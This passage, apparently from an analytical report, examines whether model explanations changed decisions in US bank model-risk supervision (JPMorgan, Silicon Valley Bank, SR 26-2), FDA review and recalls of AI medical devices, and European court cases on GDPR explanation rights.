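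The US Federal Reserve's stress tests gave supervisors a public way to act on weaknesses in modelling. In 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's plan for dividends and share buybacks, although the bank had enough capital to pass the numerical test. It objected partly because the bank was poor at projecting revenue and losses under stress in important parts of its business. Citigroup revised its process and passed the following year. The published decision described the weaknesses only in general terms, so readers can't tell which models changed.

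Wells Fargo disclosed a more specific fault in 2018. An internal review had found a calculation error in the software the bank used to decide whether struggling borrowers qualified for easier mortgage terms. The bank eventually reported that the error had led it to wrongly deny help to about 870 customers, of whom about 545 lost their homes to foreclosure. The problem dated to 2010, and the bank did not correct the original error until 2015. This counts as a changed model, but the bank did not disclose whether someone found the error by reading the formula or by noticing odd results.

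Surveys show that banks use explanation tools widely, but not what the tools achieve. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms using AI, 81% applied some explanation method, and Shapley values were among the most popular. Yet 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, often because they had bought it from someone else. The published results do not include the number of firms that found a fault or changed a model because of an explanation.

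Validation may also discourage banks from choosing complex models. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that existing rules on model risk can be hard to meet with AI models that are difficult to explain. They suggest that regulators accept less explainability in return for better performance, with safeguards. As with adverse-action notices, the effect on banks' choices is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

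### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Official investigations of a trading loss and a bank collapse are much more detailed than the surveys. In the first case, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office in London lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The office measured its risk with a value-at-risk model, which estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of trading days, in this case 5%.

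In January 2012 the office's positions were pushing the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its value-at-risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The positions had not become safer, and over the first quarter the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value.

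JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model had passed an independent review nine months after supervisors issued SR 11-7. The bank's own task force described what went wrong in a January 2013 report. The developer had never built a value-at-risk model before, and staff ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. The reviewers concentrated on the method and on test results from the office that wanted the model. They did not compare its results with the old model's because they reasoned that a more sophisticated model would give different and better numbers.

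The most serious error was in one line of arithmetic. The model needed the relative change in certain default rates from one day to the next. The developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

$$\text{intended: }\frac{r_1-r_0}{(r_1+r_0)/2}\qquad\qquad \text{actual: }\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1+r_0}$$

If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet should have given a change of 40%, but it gave 20%. The error always halved the measured change, which made the portfolio look less volatile. The task force could not tell how much of the fall in value-at-risk came from this error, partly because the error may not have affected every instrument.

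Anyone who read the formula could have found the error. As the losses grew, a reviewer rechecked the model and noticed that it was not using the calculation the review group had approved. The bank dropped the model in May 2012 and found the division error only afterward. In its next quarterly report, the bank used the old model and put the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter at $129 million, instead of the $67 million it had announced a month earlier.

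The case therefore counts as a stopped model. The losses prompted an inspection, which found the faults. The case also shows that a formal review can involve very little inspection. SR 11-7 had warned about incentives and competence, and both were problems here, since the office wanted a lower number and the reviewers relied on the office's tests. A side-by-side comparison with the old model would probably have been more useful than a post hoc explanation.

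### Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate model

Silicon Valley Bank changed a correct model of how much a rise in interest rates would reduce its economic value of equity, which is the value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. The bank had taken in large deposits from technology companies, which could withdraw them at any time, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise.

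After the collapse, the Federal Reserve found in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that the bank had exceeded its own limits on this measure on and off since 2017. In April 2022, as rates were rising, the bank responded by changing the model to assume that customers would keep their deposits for longer.

This helped because cheap deposits are worth more to a bank when rates are high, and that gain offsets more of the losses on bonds the longer customers leave their money in place. In a simplified example, a bank has assets of $100 billion, deposits of $92 billion and equity of $8 billion. Each percentage-point rise in interest rates reduces the value of its assets by 5% and the value of its deposit liabilities by about 1% for each year that it assumes the money will stay.

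| Assumed life of deposits | Loss on assets | Offset from deposits | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.0 billion | $1.84 billion | $3.16 billion (about 40%) |
| 4 years | $5.0 billion | $3.68 billion | $1.32 billion (about 17%) |

Silicon Valley Bank's bonds and customers are the same in both rows, so the new assumption reduced the reported risk but not the actual risk. The Federal Reserve's review found little support for the assumption. Most of the deposits were recent, the customers were unusual, and depositors tend to move their money sooner when rates rise. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it, because managers were more concerned about falling rates and short-term profit.

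Federal Reserve examiners criticised Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate modelling in November 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

This case belongs under "no visible effect" because the warning did not alter what the bank owned. The model did change, so a literal reading of the categories would put the case under "model changed", but the change repaired no fault. Managers had a readable measure, a limit and repeated breaches, so the risk was not hidden in an opaque model. They lacked a reviewer with enough influence to reject a convenient assumption, or an examiner who would force the issue earlier.

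### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three elements of validation but gives banks much more freedom in applying them.

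| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods, including some based on expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, but not generative or agentic AI |
| Timing of reviews | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
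| Effective challenge | Requires incentives, competence and influence | Requires expertise, independence and the standing to get changes made |

Under the new approach, a bank decides how closely to examine a model based on its complexity, its purpose and how much depends on it. Banks may use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, provided they take extra care. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as more practical ways to check conceptual soundness. This gives explanation tools an official place in validation, but a bank could choose benchmarking instead.

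The definition of a model now excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still be covered because it was a statistical model, even though it ran in spreadsheets. Parts of Wells Fargo's mortgage software might no longer be covered.

The agencies also state that the guidance is not enforceable and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says instead that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC used that power against JPMorgan in January 2013, after the bank had already lost the money. Examiners now have a weaker basis for challenging a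 doubtful assumption, like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, before it causes losses.

Other changes may weaken it further. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's leading Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The new guidance is defensible, since annual reviews of minor models take time that validators could spend on important ones. Its effect will depend on whether banks redirect that time.

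### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for these systems as part of their general risk management. The guidance still covers machine-learning credit models like the one in the example.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Five agencies had asked the industry similar questions in March 2021, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The security company DefenseStorm (2026) noted that the new request had not appeared by mid-June 2026. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still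 described it as planned. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

Meanwhile, bank examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners. State attorneys general also asked Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

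In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI. The framework is mainly meant for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests classifying these systems by the possible consequences of failure, their power to act and the degree of human oversight, not by how sophisticated they are. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

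*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of nine factors a bank could consider when assessing a system's risk. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. A bank that used a language model to refuse loans would still have to give applicants accurate reasons under Regulation B, but neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework would require it to show a validator how the model reached them.

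## Medical device review by the US Food and Drug Administration

Banks validate their own models, but medical device companies must satisfy an outside agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before selling a device in the United States. The law treats much medical software as a device, including AI that reads scans. FDA reviewers rely mainly on measurements of how well a product performs, though the agency could also reject a product because its workings looked unsound.

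### Clearance routes and the evidence they demand

Almost all AI devices reach the market by the least demanding route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | AI devices, 1995 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the older one | 668 |
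| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | The benefits outweigh the risks, given suitable safeguards | 20 |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The device is safe and effective, normally with clinical studies | 3 |

The 510(k) route does not require a prospective test on patients, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The older device may also have reached the market without one. For AI that reads images, makers usually test the software on stored scans with known diagnoses.

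A reviewer can use test results to work out how accurate a piece of diagnostic software is without knowing how it recognises disease. Suppose a company builds software that flags brain scans showing signs of bleeding, so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The company tests it on 200 scans with bleeding and 200 without. It flags 184 of the first group and 14 of the second, so it catches 92% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 7% of the other scans. In a hospital where one scan in ten shows bleeding, 1,000 scans would produce 92 correct flags and 63 false ones, so about 59% of the flags would be right.

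But suppose most of the scans with bleeding came from a trauma centre whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner. Software that had learned only to detect the mark could score just as well. A heat map or a test on scans from another hospital might expose the problem.

The FDA requires makers of most image-reading software to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. Reviewers can learn from this description how the company built the software, but not which image features a neural network learned to use.

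### How much cleared devices explain

Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA cleared 104 AI products that help doctors interpret medical images. Of these, 59% were triage tools like the software in the example, which flag urgent cases, and another 19% marked suspicious spots on the image. More products gave no explanation than gave any single type. Most of those that did give one showed where the finding was, with a box or a heat map. Five described the finding in words, such as "round", five gave measurements, one displayed similar cases from its training data, and none offered a counterfactual.

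Triage tools explain little partly because the rules for their category let them flag a scan but not mark the suspected problem on it. If a maker adds marks, the product moves into a different category, where the maker generally has to show that doctors read images better with the software's help. Testing the software by itself is usually enough for a triage tool, so makers have a reason to leave explanations out.

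These figures are three years old. The consultancy Hardian Health puts the number of authorised AI devices of all kinds at just over 1,500 in *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* There seems, however, to be no newer count of the explanations they offer.

The FDA publishes a summary of each device it clears or approves. In a more recent study, the summaries of 1,012 AI devices reviewed up to December 2024 scored an average of 3.3 out of 17 for transparency about how the makers developed the models and how well they worked. The average rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021. Nearly half the summaries reported no clinical study, and over half gave no performance figure. A low score means that hospitals lack information, but the FDA may have had it, because its reviewers see a much fuller, confidential file.

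### The exception for decision-support software

Explanation matters much more for software that advises doctors without analysing images. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some of this software from the legal definition of a device, so that it needs no clearance at all. The agency's current reading of the exception is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it reissued with a small correction on 29 January 2026. The software must meet four conditions:

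1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, and does not replace their judgement or advise patients directly.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

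About three-quarters of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 were for radiology. Software that reads images fails the first condition, no matter how well its output is explained. For other software, the fourth condition can determine whether the FDA regulates the product.

To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and the inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the patient information relevant to the recommendation and point out missing data. A developer can do all this for a complex or secret algorithm, so the condition does not require a transparent model. Much of the recommended information concerns data and test results, so the agency treats evidence of performance as part of the explanation.

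The FDA gives an example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the rest of the patient's record. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and reports its overall performance. But doctors cannot see exactly which information it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The software is therefore a device that needs the agency's oversight.

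Another example is software that ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. It also counts as a device, because it does not supply the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. Similar software that ranks chemotherapy drugs is exempt because it does both.

Even a good explanation is of little use to a doctor who has no time to read it. The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the fourth condition, partly because time pressure worsens automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. The agency does not intend to regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary records, but it will regulate one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. In 2026 the agency moved this test from the third condition to the fourth, as Faruq and Deoras explained to developers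 in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

The FDA also decided not to enforce its rules against software that recommends a single option, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software would otherwise be exempt. Another law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), concludes that the new guidance lets more products reach the market without review.

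The exception gives developers a strong reason to build software that lets doctors see the basis for its recommendations. This fits the category "choice of model constrained in advance", although nobody has published a count of developers who changed their designs to qualify. But a developer that explains its software well also avoids the review that would have tested the software's performance. The FDA doesn't routinely check the explanation first, because developers can decide for themselves that a product is exempt. Doctors are then the main safeguard against recommendations that are clearly explained but bad.

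### Recalls of AI devices

Once a device is on sale, the clearest public sign of a fault is a recall, in which a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules. Companies start most recalls themselves, and some recalls consist only of a software update.

In November 2024 Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database and found recalls for 60 of them. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a broadly similar rate among 903 devices. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls by official cause.

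| Study | AI devices examined | Recalls | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 devices (6.3%), 182 recall events | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 events) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices (4.8%) | Problems with how people used the device (12 recalled devices) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 recalls | Software design (68 recalls) |

About 43% of the recall events that Lee and colleagues counted happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

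Many of the faults had nothing to do with the AI model. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 29 combined software with hardware. Recalls affected 2% of the software-only products and 12% of the combined ones. Companies have recalled AI devices because of a weak battery or a faulty locking mechanism on a scanner. Other faults were more closely related to the model's task, such as one product's low sensitivity, which delayed diagnoses.

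No cause on Chen and colleagues' list concerns an explanation, but this is weak evidence that explanations played no part in the recalls. The FDA's standard categories don't include one for explanations, and a fault that an engineer found with a heat map could be recorded under "software design". In 37 of the 162 recalls, the official cause was still "under investigation". The categories also don't record who noticed a fault or how, so for most recalls it is unknown how the fault was found.

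The studies offer some evidence that clinical testing matters. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. Ren and colleagues found that companies recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the devices, the link was weaker and quite uncertain. Companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways, so the comparison can't show that a study would have prevented a recall.

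### Reports of malfunctions and injuries

Companies and hospitals must also report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 such reports filed between 2010 and 2023 to AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies bacteria and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, so these are not necessarily the worst products.

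The reports are a poor guide to what went wrong. None recorded where the event happened, and 73% left out whether the person reporting it was a health professional. The database lists two deaths, but the descriptions attribute neither to the device. In another case, a patient with serious chest pain had earlier received a falsely reassuring result from software that analyses heart scans. The company traced the mistake to a human analyst.

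Other reviews had the same problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports and found that 108 might involve the AI, while 148 contained too little information to tell. A news investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, covers a navigation system for sinus surgery. A Johnson & Johnson unit added machine learning to the system in 2021. Before that, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunction or injury in the system's first three years or so, and more arrived after the change. Unconfirmed reports can't establish whether the algorithm, the surgeon or the older equipment was at fault.

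Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes the most detailed breakdown, an analysis of 266 safety events. About 82% involved problems getting the right data into the AI, such as a poor image, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. In 4% of events, or about 11, users recognised the danger and stepped in before anyone was hurt. An explanation might help users do this, but they can also spot a bad result because it conflicts with what they see in the patient.

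Some faults would not appear in individual reports even if every user filled in the form perfectly. Babic and colleagues imagine software that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The software greatly overestimates the risk overall, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still not have it. A heat map for one patient would not reveal the fault either. To find it, someone has to compare many predictions with patients' outcomes, as outside researchers did with a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic.

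### Clearances changed because of an explanation

Researchers have searched the FDA's recall database, its adverse-event reports and the public summaries of about 1,000 AI devices. Their published findings include no case in which the FDA refused, narrowed or changed a clearance because of something an explanation revealed.

However, these searches were unlikely to find one. They began with products that had already reached the market, and the public summaries cover only successful applications. Refused applications and the questions reviewers put to companies are mostly confidential. A reviewer could have read a company's description of its algorithm, noticed a dubious input and made the company remove it, without leaving a public trace. Researchers looking for narrowed clearances would need to compare the uses companies applied for with those the FDA allowed.

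For now, explanations submitted for clearance belong under "no visible effect", though this classification is less certain than in the banking cases. An official investigation into JPMorgan's losses described the review of its model in detail, and no comparable account exists for an AI device.

### Validation versus explanation in medicine

Some researchers think regulators are right to put performance first. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods cannot justify trusting a decision about an individual patient. Suppose software diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and produces a heat map highlighting part of one lung. The doctor still does not know whether the software responded to cloudy tissue, the outline of the heart or something irrelevant in the same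 area. Doctors may well assume that it responded to what they would have looked for, and trust it more than they should. The researchers recommend thorough validation rather than reliance on explanations, although they accept that explanations can help developers look for faults.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn, as Rudin does, that a post hoc explanation may not match the model's actual reasoning. They want regulators to concentrate on evidence that a device is safe and effective, including clinical trials where appropriate, whereas Rudin calls for transparent models.

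*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* notes that doctors widely prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Regulators can approve such a drug because trials show that it helps patients. The case for accepting unexplained AI devices on the same basis is weaker, because only six of the 691 cleared by July 2023 had a public summary that reported a randomised trial. Software performance can also fall when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats a different mix of patients.

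The best argument for explanation is that validation measures how software performs across a group, but a doctor treats one patient. The doctor may know something that isn't in the software's data, such as the patient's bad reaction to a similar drug years ago. If the software shows that its advice rests on studies that excluded people with that history, the doctor has good reason to ignore it. A 90% accuracy figure doesn't help the doctor tell whether this patient is among the other 10%. The FDA's examples of exempt software fit this argument because the software shows the doctor which studies or guidelines match the patient and which information is missing.

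Explanations may also reveal faults that test results hide. Babic and colleagues describe hypothetical software that judges moles by their contrast with the surrounding skin, so it raises too many false alarms for pale patients. A test that reported only an average could miss this. Breaking down the results by skin tone would expose the fault, but only if someone thought to do it. A developer who learned that the software relied on contrast would know to check this.

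Trust is a less convincing reason. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites evidence that opaque reasoning lowered clinicians' confidence in AI even when its results were reliable, which could lead them to ignore good advice. But an explanation that raises confidence in reliable software may do the same for unreliable software, as Ghassemi and colleagues fear.

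Neither side defends selling untested software, and advocates of validation see a use for explanations among developers. The two sides disagree mainly about whether explanations help doctors with patients, which trials with clinicians can test directly. The FDA's records can't settle the question, because none of these studies compared recall rates for devices that offer explanations with rates for similar devices that don't.

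## Explanations ordered by European courts and regulators

In the European Union, the right to an explanation of an automated decision comes from data protection law, so it covers almost every industry. That law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. National and regional authorities enforce it through orders and fines, and people can also go to court.

### Articles 15 and 22

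Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them, such as the refusal of an online credit application. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

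Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If it makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Other articles require organisations to give some of this information in advance, but people who want to know why they were refused usually have to ask, whereas a US lender must at least offer its reasons.

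The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether organisations had to explain individual decisions or only describe their systems in general terms.

### A refused ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian case settled much of that disagreement. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, relying on an automated credit assessment by a company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain its assessment. The company challenged the order, claiming its method was a trade secret. On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company and gave it two weeks to supply the information or properly justify withholding it.

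The company supplied nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but in January 2020 the city refused, on the grounds that the company had already disclosed enough. CK appealed to Vienna's administrative court. In its later referral to the EU's highest court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) wrote that the city had no power to second-guess a final judgment. To enforce that judgment itself, the Vienna court had to specify what the company should disclose, so it appointed a university professor as an expert. The expert's report, which arrived in February 2022, listed four things that CK needed:

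1. The facts about CK that the company had used, such as date of birth, address or sex.
2. The formula that produced the score.
3. The value the company gave CK for each factor.
4. The ranges within which different facts receive the same value, such as an age band.

With this information, CK could have recalculated the score and seen which facts lowered it. But a company could make up a formula that gave the right answer for one customer, so the expert also wanted a list of at least 100 people the company had scored by the same method around the same time. The company would have to show its full calculations for all of them, or for at least 25 chosen by the court. If doubts remained, an expert should get access to the company's systems.

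The Vienna court had good reason to want these checks, because it thought the company's account was highly likely to be untrue. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and that the resulting score showed very good creditworthiness. Yet the operator had concluded from the company's assessment that CK could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

A less damning possibility is that the operator set an unusually high threshold for the score. In *Explaining credit scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), professors of law and of AI in business, suggest that the operator probably applied a fixed threshold, which was not part of the proceedings. If so, even a perfect account of the score would have explained only part of the refusal, because it would have left out the threshold.

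### The 2025 judgment

The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2022. The Court of Justice paused the case while it considered another about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. In the SCHUFA case, it ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. It answered the Vienna court on 27 February 2025.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision worked and why it produced its result. A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how, even if the method is complex. A complex formula alone or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that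 a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The judgment gave CK only part of what the expert had proposed for checking the company's honesty. If the company had sent the operator a different credit profile from the one it showed CK, CK could demand a copy of the profile sent to the operator as personal data. The company would also have to explain why the two results differed. But CK had no automatic right to see other people's scores to test the explanation.

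Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed material to the authority or court, which decides in each case how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, so a judge could examine the formula and the comparison cases even if CK never saw them.

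Langenbucher and Bauer doubt that counterfactuals, which describe changes that would have led to a different decision, will help consumers much, because when only the company can run its model, it can choose the ones that make it look best. For example, if an applicant scores 480 and needs 500, several different changes might each add the missing 20 points, and the company could mention only the most flattering one.

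| If this fact had been different | New score |
|---|---|
| The applicant had paid a late phone bill on time | 505 |
| The applicant had been five years older | 510 |
| The applicant had lived in another district | 520 |

All three statements are true, but a company that disclosed only the first would give the applicant an accurate and easily understood reason while concealing that the address counted against the applicant more than the late bill did. Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body with access to the model produce the explanations instead.

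They also object that withholding the formula prevents consumers from taking it to their own expert. This may read too much into the judgment, which says that a formula is not a sufficient explanation but does not require companies to keep it secret. A court can also appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did, but this protects only people who are prepared to go to court.

### Austria after the judgment

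The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so CK's case went back to the Vienna court, which does not appear to have published a decision since. Seven years after the original order became final, there is no public sign that CK has received an explanation or that anyone has reconsidered the refusal.

The Austrian data protection authority responded to the judgment faster. Twelve days later, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) warned the financial services trade association in a circular that a general description of credit scoring would probably no longer be enough. It said that explanations had to address the individual's case and that companies that failed to provide them could be fined. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that a court also ruled against a credit agency that had denied making automated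 decisions.

In September 2025 the authority went further and banned the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a customer for automated decisions without the customer's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. An energy supplier had confirmed the customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later, using a KSV1870 score. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection. The ban covers only that customer, and the authority imposed it because the score lacked a legal basis, not because an explanation had revealed a fault in the score.

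Austria's highest administrative court has since limited the right. In April 2021 a man asked a credit agency for the data it held about him. The authority and a lower court both decided that the agency owed him an explanation of its scoring. The highest court overturned the lower court's ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that the man's score led to a particular decision that significantly affected him (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up the score in 2019, but the possibility that this led to such a decision was not enough.

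This rule could make it hard for people who suspect that a score has harmed them to prove it, since they may need information from the agency. The man still had no final ruling more than five years after his request.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Ride-hailing drivers have used the same articles to challenge dismissals. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers against Uber and its rival Ola. The dispute with Ola was partly about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it assigned to drivers.

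Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply because humans had reviewed its decisions to dismiss drivers. The court found the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database. It also rejected trade secrecy as grounds for withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. Uber had to disclose the factors it took into account and their general weighting, so that the drivers could understand and challenge their dismissals.

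Uber responded with more information about the human reviews, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case. Uber disclosed nothing about the automated part of the decisions and again argued that they were not automated. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. At €4,000 a day for 146 days, the penalties had reached €584,000, and they would continue to grow until Uber complied. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model.

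Neither ADCU nor Eurofound reports that Uber gave a full explanation, reinstated either driver or altered its system. The penalty compensated the drivers for Uber's silence but did not settle whether the dismissals were justified. It is also unclear what Ola disclosed after the ruling, or whether it changed anything.

### Card refusals in Berlin and Hamburg

Two German authorities have fined financial companies for failing to explain why they refused credit cards. In the Berlin case, a bank's algorithm rejected an online application from a customer with a high income and a good credit history. The customer doubted the result and asked why, but received only generic information about credit scoring, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Privacy in the Banking Sector* (2023).

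The authority fined the bank €300,000 in May 2023. Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank and notes that the bank's silence made the decision harder to contest. The fine was more than half of the €549,410 in penalties that the Berlin authority imposed on private organisations that year (BlnBDI, 2024).

The Hamburg case was similar but involved several customers. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the city's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine for an unnamed financial company. Its software had rejected card applications from people with good credit, and the company had not adequately answered their requests for reasons. The company accepted the fine. The authority reduced the amount because the company made considerable efforts to improve how it handled such requests.

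That improvement may help future applicants understand and contest refusals. Like the remedy US examiners obtained from auto lenders, it changes the explanations and not the model. The Hamburg authority did not say whether the refusals were wrong, or whether the company reconsidered them or examined the software that had rejected creditworthy people.

### Time taken and changes made

| Case | Time taken | What the company disclosed | Change to the decision or model |
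|---|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet | More than five years from the final Austrian order to the EU judgment | A favourable score and a claim of equal weighting | None known |
| Uber | Six months from the appeal ruling to the penalty ruling, after several years of dispute | Details of human reviews, but not of the automated part | None reported |
| Ola | Unclear after the April 2023 ruling | Unclear | None known |
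| Berlin bank | Unclear before the May 2023 fine | Generic information about scoring | None known |
| Hamburg company | Unclear before the September 2025 announcement | Inadequate answers | None reported, but better handling of requests |

All five cases count as having no visible effect. But they are weak evidence about what a good explanation can achieve, because in at least four of them the company had not provided one by the time a court or authority ruled. They are better evidence of how long a determined company can avoid explaining itself. An estimate of how often explanations change decisions once people receive them could reasonably exclude these cases.

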